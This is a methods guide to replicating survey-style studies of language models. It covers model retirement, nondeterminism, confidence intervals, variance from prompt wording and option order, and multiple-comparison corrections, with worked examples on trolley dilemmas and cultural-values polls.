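Output length was a much clearer signal, as it had been for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone who repeats a survey study can compare the average length of the new answers with that of the old ones without collecting more data. A large difference suggests that something about the model or its settings has changed, even if the share of Yes answers has not.

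Choosing questions that divide the model can favor unclear questions, because a model can seem undecided when the wording is ambiguous. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the selected questions, he found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. He documented the faults but kept the questions, since removing them halfway through would have changed the measurement.

### How often the original model is gone

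In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of medical papers for named language models and looked up when each model's developer had retired it or planned to. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the retirement date fell less than two years after publication or had already passed. In 2.9%, the model had been retired by the time the paper came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired in October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after that.

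The real share is probably higher than 41.6%. Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers whose abstracts named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are the hardest to repeat. They also counted GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since scheduled at least one version of it for shutdown.

A retirement date shows only that nobody can repeat a study after that day. To find out how many studies researchers can repeat while models are still available, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, took 85 papers from two leading conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team got only five to run. They fully reproduced none of the five, partly reproduced two and failed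 to reproduce three. (They call this reproduction, but they collected new answers, so it was direct replication.)

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied too little to use. Eight did not name the model, and only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 more promising studies, missing files were as common as outdated software, and retired models affected five.

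The three failures are hard to interpret. One original study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated this 15 times and never got above 56%. The original study did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir's team had to pick one. The original figure may have been too high, or the two teams may have tested different models, and nobody can now tell which.

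The partial successes also call for caution. The team counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results, and in one study that range was very wide. One measure of how well GPT-3.5 detected security flaws varied between 50% and 82% over 30 repetitions of the same test, so almost any plausible original figure would have passed.

Angermeir and colleagues rejected the assumption that newer models will at least match old results, because their re-runs sometimes did worse than the originals. One prompting technique improved summaries of Python code in the original study but made them worse in the re-run, which probably used a later version of GPT-3.5.

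### What to save

A dated version name, a file of saved answers and a downloadable model each protect against a different loss. A replicator can use the version name to request the right model until the company retires it, but the name does not record system prompts, filters or the software that runs the model.

As long as someone keeps a study's answers, anyone can check the counting, classify the answers differently or find a flaw in the questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor did. The saved answers also show what the whole system returned on the day they were collected, including the effects of any hidden prompt. They cannot show how the model would have answered questions nobody asked, such as the untested wordings for o1-mini.

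Researchers can re-run a study on the same model after it has been updated or withdrawn only if the model is downloadable. Some developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, release the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A researcher who has the weights can run the same model years later with any prompt and no hidden additions to it. They can also read off the exact probability the model gives to "Yes" as its next word, while users of a closed model usually have to estimate it from repeated runs. Michaelov and colleagues advise storing a copy of the model, because a developer can update or withdraw the download too. They also advise recording the software and hardware, which can affect the answers.

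They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. They accept the use of a closed model to show that some system can do a certain thing, because one example is enough, and to study how AI products affect people.

This second exception covers many survey studies. If the question is what ChatGPT tells people who ask about pushing someone off a bridge, then the hidden prompt and the filters are part of what is being studied, and a downloadable model that few people use is a poor substitute. The result still applies only to ChatGPT as it was on the day of the test. For a claim about language models in general, the argument for open weights is much stronger. Researchers can do both, since adding a downloadable model to a study of ChatGPT takes little extra work and lets others re-test exactly the same model later.

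### What to run when the original version is gone

The choice depends on what has survived.

| What is left | What to run | What a different result would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The original version | The original prompts on that version, before its shutdown date | That the first researchers made a mistake, since filters or software may have changed |
| Another model from the same study | The original prompts on that model and on the closest successor to the missing one | That the missing model would now answer differently |
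| Only the saved answers | A re-analysis of those answers, then the original prompts on current models | That the original numbers were wrong, unless the re-analysis finds an error |
| Only the published paper | A test of the general claim on current models, at least one of them downloadable | Anything about the original numbers |

A replicator can check the procedure by re-running it on a model from the original study that is still available. If that model gives the same results as before, the prompts and settings are probably right, and a different result from the substitute model probably reflects a difference between the models. If the original model's results have changed too, the replicator should look for the reason before drawing conclusions about the substitute.

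GPT-4o's Yes rate on the trolley prompt shifted by 11 points between Pfeffer and colleagues' study and Himmelreich's replication, so a gap of that size between o1-mini and its successor, o3-mini, would have been weak evidence that the two models differ. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o's rate barely changed, while o3-mini's was about 37 points below o1-mini's, so the two reasoning models probably do differ on that prompt. That difference does not show that Pfeffer and colleagues' figure for o1-mini was wrong.

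Whether a different result counts against the original study also depends on what the study claimed. "o1-mini recommends pushing in 40% of runs" is a claim about one version, so no result from another model can refute it. "Reasoning models are more willing to push" is a claim about a class of models and should also hold for o3-mini. If it doesn't, that counts against the claim, though the claim may have been true of models in 2024 and no longer be true, since some reported effects shrink in newer models.

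The close match between o3-mini and o1-mini on the trolley problem supports the general claim that reasoning models choose to pull the lever. It is weaker evidence that the original figure was accurate, because two different models can give the same answer for different reasons.

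## How many answers to collect and how to calculate the uncertainty

Pfeffer and colleagues asked GPT-4o the trolley question 1,000 times, enough to estimate its Yes rate for that prompt to within about three percentage points. Himmelreich then moved the rate from 14% to 100% by describing the scenario. More runs of the original prompt would have narrowed the margin of error but not revealed this effect, because every run used the same words.

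"Sample size" in a survey study can mean the number of runs, prompt variants, items (separate questions or scenarios) or models. Having more of one does not make up for having too few of another.

### The uncertainty of one percentage

Suppose a researcher runs one prompt 100 times and gets 90 Yes answers. The 90% is an estimate of how often the model would answer Yes over endless runs of that prompt. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a percentage:

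(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 Yes answers in 100 runs, the interval is about 83% to 94%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails when all the answers agree. In the 2026 forum post on the PhilPapers Survey, GPT-4o refused to push the man off the footbridge in all five runs. The simple formula gives a range of 0% to 0% for pushing, which wrongly implies that the model never would. The Wilson interval is 0% to 43%. For the 2025 post, which had only one answer, "Push", the Wilson interval is 21% to 100%, so the two ranges overlap.

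*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both formulas on simulated data with a known true value. With 100 answers, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained that value only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson intervals performed well even in smaller samples. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate Wilson intervals.

Comparing two prompts takes more runs than measuring one. With 100 runs of each prompt and rates near 50%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 20 points (80% power). Detecting a 10-point difference with the same power takes about 400 runs of each prompt.

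### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the need for repeats, because the same prompt often still produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which an open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

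The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so other people's traffic can very slightly change a model's token probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ.

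Hardware can also affect a model's results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's scores on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9 points. The variation disappeared when the software used 32-bit numbers, which have more digits than the usual 16-bit ones.

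Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. The change made the software slower, and the results are identical only on chips of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method for getting identical results on different types of chip.

A researcher who uses a company's model over the internet usually controls none of this. Long answers are the most likely to change, since every token is another chance for a near tie between possible next tokens. A one-word answer from a model that strongly favours one option will rarely change.

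A temperature of 0 hides how probable each answer is and can also change the average. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in which a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly ranges evenly from one third to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%, so the average score rises from 67% to 75%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

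### Eight wordings of one question

Now suppose the researcher writes seven more versions of the prompt and runs each of the eight versions 100 times. The Yes rates are 90, 35, 80, 10, 95, 60, 25 and 85%, which average 60%. There are two ways to calculate the margin of error for that average.

One way to calculate the uncertainty is to pool all 800 answers. The standard error is then √(0.6 × 0.4/800), or 1.7 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

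The other method is to treat the eight variants' percentages as the sample. The standard error is then s/√V, where s is the standard deviation of the percentages and V is the number of variants. Here s is 32.7 points, so the standard error is 32.7/√8, or 11.6 points. A standard deviation based on only eight values is rough, so the multiplier is 2.36 (from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The margin of error is 27 points.

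The 3-point margin applies to the average the researcher would get by running these eight wordings endlessly, while the 27-point margin applies to the average over all the wordings the researcher would accept as the same question. The claim "The model says Yes about 60% of the time when asked this question" covers all of those wordings, so it needs the 27-point margin.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for tests with right answers, between accuracy on the questions in the test and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

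A margin of error calculated from one prompt wording and one judge is too narrow for a claim about other wordings and judges, and the problem gets worse as the data grow. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge which of two chatbot answers was better, each using five prompt wordings. He calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording, then checked whether they contained the average for all 15 combinations. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for a single combination.

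In the invented example, the eight separate percentages are more informative than their average, even when the average is reported with the right margin of error. Only one of the eight variants had a Yes rate near 60%. A researcher who had written only the fourth variant would have reported 10%, and one who had written only the fifth would have reported 95%.

The wide margin also depends on the variants being fair examples of the same question. Messing dropped one variant from a multiple-choice test because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many answers before they reached a choice. Without that variant, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Keeping it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised that to 70%. Researchers must remove a variant that changes the task, but they should identify it by reading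 the prompts, not by looking for inconvenient results.

### Splitting the error into its sources

A questionnaire with several items has more sources of error. It is easiest to work with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, because variances from independent sources add up. For one model, Messing's formula for the variance of an average simplifies to:

variance of the mean = σ²(items)/I + σ²(variants)/V + σ²(items × variants)/(I × V) + σ²(runs)/(I × V × R)

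I is the number of items, V the number of variants and R the number of runs of each combination. Each σ² is the variance from one source. The third term covers wordings that affect some items differently from others. R appears only in the last term, so extra runs leave the other three unchanged. If a claim concerns only the items in the questionnaire, the first term drops out.

The eight-variant example has one item, so only the variant and run terms remain. The average run variance is about 1,477 in squared percentage points. The eight percentages have a variance of 1,071. About 15 of that (1,477/100) is run noise, and the other 1,057 comes from the wording (figures are rounded). The variance of the mean is 1,057/8 + 1,477/800, or 132 + 2, and its square root is 11.6, the same standard error as before. Run noise contributes less than 2% of the variance of the mean, and the 800 answers estimate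 the average about as precisely as 19 answers would if each came from a different wording.

Repeated runs have the same limit on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated results on the same problem for several models on a programming test. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At 0.59, running each problem ten times gives about as much precision as running 1.6 times as many problems once each. At 0.95, it gives only as much as running 5% more problems once each.

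### Planning a study on a fixed budget

The number of answers a study needs is the product of the numbers of items, variants, runs and models. The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed total. The table uses the variances from the invented example and a total of 800 answers throughout.

| Variants | Runs of each variant | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | ±27 |
| 20 | 40 | ±15 |
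| 40 | 20 | ±11 |
| 80 | 10 | ±8 |

Eight variants with ten runs each would have given ±29, almost the same as with 100 runs each, from a tenth as many answers. Few questions have 80 wordings that mean the same thing, though. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten variants, with two experts confirming before the study that the wordings are equivalent. It might be better to use the 800 answers for ten items, with eight variants of each item and ten runs of each variant.

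Kishore also shows how agreement between runs can give false confidence. In his simulated data, models rate the politeness of language learners' emails, and repeated ratings with one prompt and one model have an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But when differences between prompts and models count as error, the reliability of a single rating is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. He chose the variances himself, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

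In real data, the largest source of error depends on the task. When Messing analysed a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. When models judged whether answers were safe, the choice of judge was the largest source. Models also differ in how consistent their answers are between runs. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict people's views on vaccines ten times each. On one question, agreement between runs was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini.

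A small pilot is therefore worth running. Five items with four variants each, run five times, take 100 answers per model, which is enough for a rough idea of which source of variation is largest. The pilot needs at least two runs of each variant of each item. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one, so it could not separate the effect of wording from run-to-run chance. Estimates from a few variants are very uncertain, so the researcher should plan for more variation than the pilot found.

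A direct replication involves no such choices, because its items and wording are fixed and all the money can go on runs.

### Tests designed for human surveys

In a survey of 100 people, each answer comes from a different person and together they can represent a population, whereas 100 runs of a model all come from that one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating the runs as 100 participants inflates the sample size and makes the intervals too narrow.

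Models also tend to vary less than people do, which distorts significance tests and measures of effect size. Suppose two models each rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7 in 100 runs. Model A always answers 5. Model B answers 5 in 90 runs and 6 in ten. The averages differ by only a tenth of a point, but the answers vary so little that a standard t-test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference) of about 0.001. Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the standard deviation, is 0.47, which researchers who study people would usually call a medium effect. If the answers varied as much as human ones might, with a standard deviation of 1.5, d would be 0.07. For model answers, the difference in scale points or percentages is a better measure of effect size.

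Adding simulated people does not solve the problem. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, gave models the profiles of different shoppers and asked whether each would buy a product that a customer had described. They divided 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Since both halves described the same product, a sound test should have found a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases from each half and five runs of each, a standard test found one 35% to 71% of the time in nine of the ten models, while the tenth always answered Yes. A paraphrase tends to shift many simulated shoppers' answers in the same direction, so the answers of 50 shoppers are not independent.

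Their alternative treats the paraphrases as the sample. It calculates the difference between the two conditions for each paraphrase, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. In the same sneaker comparison, this test gave false alarms only 2% to 7% of the time. It can also compare two models on the same set of paraphrases.

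The test needs at least six variants to reach significance at the 5% level. Five variants allow only 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, and two of those tie for most extreme, so a valid p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. This may partly explain why Helm and Priebe found that 20 variants with five runs each detected real differences much more often than five variants with 20 runs each.

### Comparing two models on the same items

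When two models answer the same items, the researcher should subtract one model's result from the other's on each item and analyse the differences. In this invented example, each percentage is the Yes rate over 1,000 runs.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 48 |
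| Model B | 80 | 75 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Difference | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Both models have higher agreement rates on the same items, so subtracting one row from the other item by item removes the variation they share. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 4.2 points and a standard error of 4.2/√10, or 1.3. With a multiplier of 2.26 for ten values, the mean difference is 8 points plus or minus 3. If the researcher treated the rows as unrelated samples, the wide variation between items would make it 8 points plus or minus 26.

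Pairing works best when combined with enough runs to reduce the noise in each difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or repeated runs. Either pairing or repeated runs alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

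A questionnaire with few items can still miss a lot. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired study has an 80% chance of detecting:

2.8 × √((ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance between items of the true differences, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the two models' run variances, K is the number of runs per item and n is the number of items. In his example with 198 items, going from one run per item to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With ten items and the same variances, the detectable difference would be about 30 points even with unlimited runs. Smaller differences are detectable between the models in the table only because those differences vary so little between items.

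Related items add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten trolley problems that differ only in who stands on the track are closer to one item than to ten. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related items. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

### Correcting for many comparisons

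The five models in the 2025 PhilPapers post make ten pairs, so its 40 questions allow 400 comparisons. If someone repeated the survey with enough runs to test every comparison at the 5% level, about 20 would be statistically significant even if no two models differed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 400 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.05/400, or 0.000125. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real differences. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, typically to 5%. The usual method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank/number of tests. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold and counts that result, and all results with smaller p-values, as significant.

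Huang and Lee made 24 comparisons to test how prompt changes affected how closely models' predictions matched people's answers. Ten were significant before correction, seven after controlling the false discovery rate, and five after Bonferroni correction. Bonferroni is stricter and suits a study that will report any single difference as a finding, while controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for questions worth testing again.

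A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the researcher made, including unpublished ones. Because answers are easy to collect, a researcher can try eight wordings and publish only the most striking result. Readers cannot correct for the other seven if they do not know about them. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids much of the problem.

### "Significant then, not significant now"

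Suppose a study runs one prompt 100 times on each of two models and gets 60% Yes from one and 45% from the other. The 15-point difference is significant (p = 0.03). A replication of the same size gets 55% and 45%, and this 10-point difference is not significant (p = 0.16). The loss of significance does not show that the effect has disappeared.

To find out whether the effect changed, the replicator has to test the change itself. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two separate results as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Each study's difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the standard error of the change is about 10 points. The estimated effect shrank by 5 points, plus or minus 19, so the true effect could have fallen by as much as 24 points, grown by as much as 14, or stayed the same. Even if the true difference had stayed at 15 points, a replication of this size would have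 found it significant less than 60% of the time.

The same calculation can reveal a real change. GPT-4o's Yes rate on the trolley prompt fell by 16 points between Himmelreich's two sessions, with an interval from 9 to 24, so random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the drop. But that interval covers only those two sessions. Estimating how much the rate usually varies from day to day would take runs on many more dates.

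## Testing the wording, option order and labels of the questions

Repeating one prompt, even on many dates, shows only how much the answers to that prompt vary. A model that always picks the last option would give the same answer in a thousand runs, which would look like a firm opinion. To rule this out, a researcher changes features of the prompt that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and checks whether the answer changes.

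### Building a set of variants

Suppose the original prompt asks "Does social media do more good or more harm?" and offers the answers "A. More good" and "B. More harm". The table lists changes worth testing.

| Change | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options | "A. More harm", "B. More good" | A preference for a position or a letter |
| Change the labels | "1" and "2", or no labels | A preference for a label |
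| Paraphrase | "Overall, is social media beneficial or harmful?" | A reaction to particular words |
| Change the layout | Options before the question, or different punctuation | A reaction to formatting |
| Change the frame | "My sister asked me whether social media does more good or more harm. What should I tell her?" | A difference between stating a view and giving advice |
| Reverse the meaning of "Yes" | "Does it do more good than harm?" and "Does it do more harm than good?" | A tendency to agree |

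Reversing the options gives each answer a new position and a new label, so either could cause a change in the result. Oh and Demberg separated the two effects in their study of moral dilemmas by also swapping the labels while leaving the texts in place. Their original prompt showed one text (X) as Case 1, followed by another (Y) as Case 2. The next table shows what a model would choose if it preferred X for its content, and what it would choose if it followed one of two simple habits.

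| Prompt | Judges the content | Always picks what comes first | Always picks "Case 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: X, then Case 2: Y | X | X | X |
| Case 2: X, then Case 1: Y | X | X | Y |
| Case 1: Y, then Case 2: X | X | Y | Y |

The original prompt cannot tell these models apart, but the two variants together can.

Five options can be listed in 120 different orders, and the number grows quickly as options are added. Rotating a list of five takes only five versions to put every option in every position once. A scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would be confusing if shuffled, so it is best to present it only forwards and backwards.

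If a study asks several questions in one conversation, their order also needs testing. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the effect of a model's earlier answers on its later ones can differ between models, releases and system prompts. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids this effect.

### Checking that a variant asks the same question

A variant is a fair test only if it keeps the original meaning, because a change in meaning should change the answer. A simple check is whether a consistent person could answer the two versions differently. Someone who thinks social media does equal amounts of good and harm can answer No to both of the Yes-or-No questions above, so those questions are not exact opposites.

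Some published variants fail this check. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pairs a question about whether voting is a privilege that the law can limit with one about whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid "in any way". The analysis counts No to the first as matching Yes to the second, but someone who considers voting a right that criminals can lose could reasonably answer No to both. One of Oh and Demberg's variants changed "which case is better for autonomous driving" to "which case is better for you", which is arguably a different question.

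Including questions with an obvious answer also helps. Oh and Demberg added scenarios in which a driverless car could either kill people or spare them, with nobody else at risk. The models they tested scored highly on these across the prompt variants, so they could follow the instructions, and their inconsistency on real dilemmas must have had another cause.

A good set of variants includes a change that should alter the answer. For example, a variant of the trolley problem can put one person on the main track and five on the side track. A model that still recommends pulling the lever is probably not responding to the details of the case.

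Finally, the researcher should run the unchanged prompt twice to measure how often answers change by chance. If a model answers yes in 90% of runs and no in the rest, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Only a higher rate of disagreement is evidence that the variant made a difference.

### Option order in early models

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) report a well-known example of an order effect in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They gave psychology questionnaires to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model then known as GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. One questionnaire asked for political orientation, with options from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The model chose the last option, strongly conservative, in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. When the researchers reversed the list, it chose strongly liberal, which was now last, in 99.3%.

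The model had answered eight other questions just as uniformly, and reversing the options produced mixed results:

| Question | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 100% no | More than 99% no |
| A certain kiss from a film star, or $50? | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss, or a 1% chance of $50? | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
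| How much praise does a chairman deserve for a helpful side effect? | More than 99% "a lot" | 96% "none" |

Six of the nine answers met the researchers' standard that at least 90% of runs should still agree after the reversal. Before the reversal, the footbridge and political answers were both almost unanimous, so nothing in the data indicated that only the footbridge answer was stable.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested for the problem on a larger scale. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to "A", "B" and so on as its next word, instead of collecting runs. They repeated this with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many to test.

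For each question, the researchers calculated how far the average probability a model gave to "A" was from 1/k, where k is the number of options. An unbiased model would score zero. Every model was substantially biased, and the bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It remained when the researchers moved the label "A" to other positions in the list, so the letter itself had an effect.

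Averaging answers over all option orders removes the influence of position and label. After this averaging, the models gave all options nearly equal probabilities. This was clearest in base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The answers of models with that training varied more from question to question.

The finding undermined popular claims that a model's opinions resemble those of a particular social group, because a model that answers almost at random will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. However, the census questions ask about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, which a language model does not have. Near-random answers to these questions therefore do not show that the model would answer questions about values randomly.

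Averaging across option orders can also hide the bias it is meant to remove. A model that always picks the first of two options will choose each answer half the time if each order is used equally often. A model that picks each answer half the time in either order gives the same average, so researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at the results for each order separately.

### New labels on the driverless-car dilemmas

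The Moral Machine is a large experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave language models similar scenarios and calculated their preferences on nine dimensions, such as young over old and humans over pets. Oh and Demberg first repeated Takemoto's study with Llama 2 7B, one of the models Takemoto had tested, using 50,000 scenarios, and got almost identical results.

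After the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its calculated preferences reversed.

A model that always chooses (B) should show no moral preferences if the scenarios are balanced, but on several dimensions about three quarters of these scenarios had the same kind of person or animal in Case 1. Choosing Case 1 therefore tended to favour pets over humans, the old over the young and men over women, so a preference for a label looked like moral values. The successful direct replication could not have revealed this because it used the same unbalanced scenarios.

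Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested more models. The table shows the percentage of answers that differed when they changed one thing about the original prompt.

| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped, texts in place | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Texts swapped, labels in place | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
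| Double bars between the parts of the prompt | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |

A preference for whichever option comes first explains Mistral's pattern better than a preference for a particular label, which is the explanation they give. A model that preferred a particular label would also have changed its answers when the labels were swapped, and Mistral rarely did.

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of the scenarios, and the smaller models did so in almost none. This is a strict test, because if each of 15 variants independently changed 10% of the answers, only about a fifth of the scenarios would have the same answer throughout. The researchers also did not rerun the unchanged prompt, so chance may explain many of the 11% of answers that changed when they added double bars.

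Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their results for Llama 3.1 70B support a weaker conclusion. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, so it may have a few strong preferences and many weak ones that a change of format can override.

### Cultural values in five larger models

Those models were fairly small, apart from Llama 3.1 70B. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five of the best models available at the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from international opinion polls, reversed the answer scales, and asked for either a number or the full text of an answer.

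These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the polls, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that a model's values resemble those of Japan more than those of Brazil could therefore depend on the format. The comparison is less damaging to other claims, because each country's figure averages many people and countries therefore differ less than individuals do. A shift that is large compared with the differences between countries may be small compared with the disagreement within one country.

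In a second experiment, the models rated cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before rating a letter significantly changed the results for three of the six values tested. Telling them to act as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed the results for three values. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected the results for five.

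Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale that included one. This limits the claim to cases where the model has to choose, but it does not refute the original result, because adding an option changes the question.

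### Whether newer models are less sensitive

In tests from 2026, option order often had little effect on average scores. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured agreement with authoritarian statements in 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. Reversing the order of the options changed the average score by 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.13. Models that scored high with one order also scored high with the other (correlation 0.93).

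Individual answers can change with the order of the options even when the overall rate barely does. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of three options was "unknown". On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on the position of the options. These switches mostly cancelled out, so using one fixed order instead of all three rotations would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points.

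Stronger models also change some answers when the options are reordered. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Claude models predicted how people with given profiles would answer the World Values Survey, an international poll. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the predictions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.6% of those by the smaller Haiku 4.5. The rates might differ when a model answers for itself.

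A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) is about models' tendency to go along with the user. In the small model OLMo-3 7B, one measure of which questions showed this tendency gave nearly the same pattern with two wordings of the user's opinion (a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but its reliability was −0.01 when the answer options were in a different order.

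The extreme reversals found in early models seem to have become rarer, at least for option order in large models. The evidence that sensitivity to wording has shrunk is much weaker. In Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem hardly depended on the order of the options but changed greatly when the prompt described the scenario. A firm answer would require testing the same set of variants on several generations of comparable models, which none of these studies did.

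### A forum post that its readers tested

*The AIs seem like EAs* shows how such tests can affect a very small study. On 9 May 2026 the post's author asked seven models, in ten configurations, where they would give money and which jobs are morally best. The author scored each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. A score of 0 meant no sign of EA, and a score of 3 meant that the answer endorsed EA by name.

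Five of the ten answers about money and seven of the ten about jobs scored 2 or 3. The author had tried slight rewordings and thought the pattern was robust. Five days later, after readers had tried other prompts, the author added a caveat that the results were "more prompt-sensitive than I'd thought".

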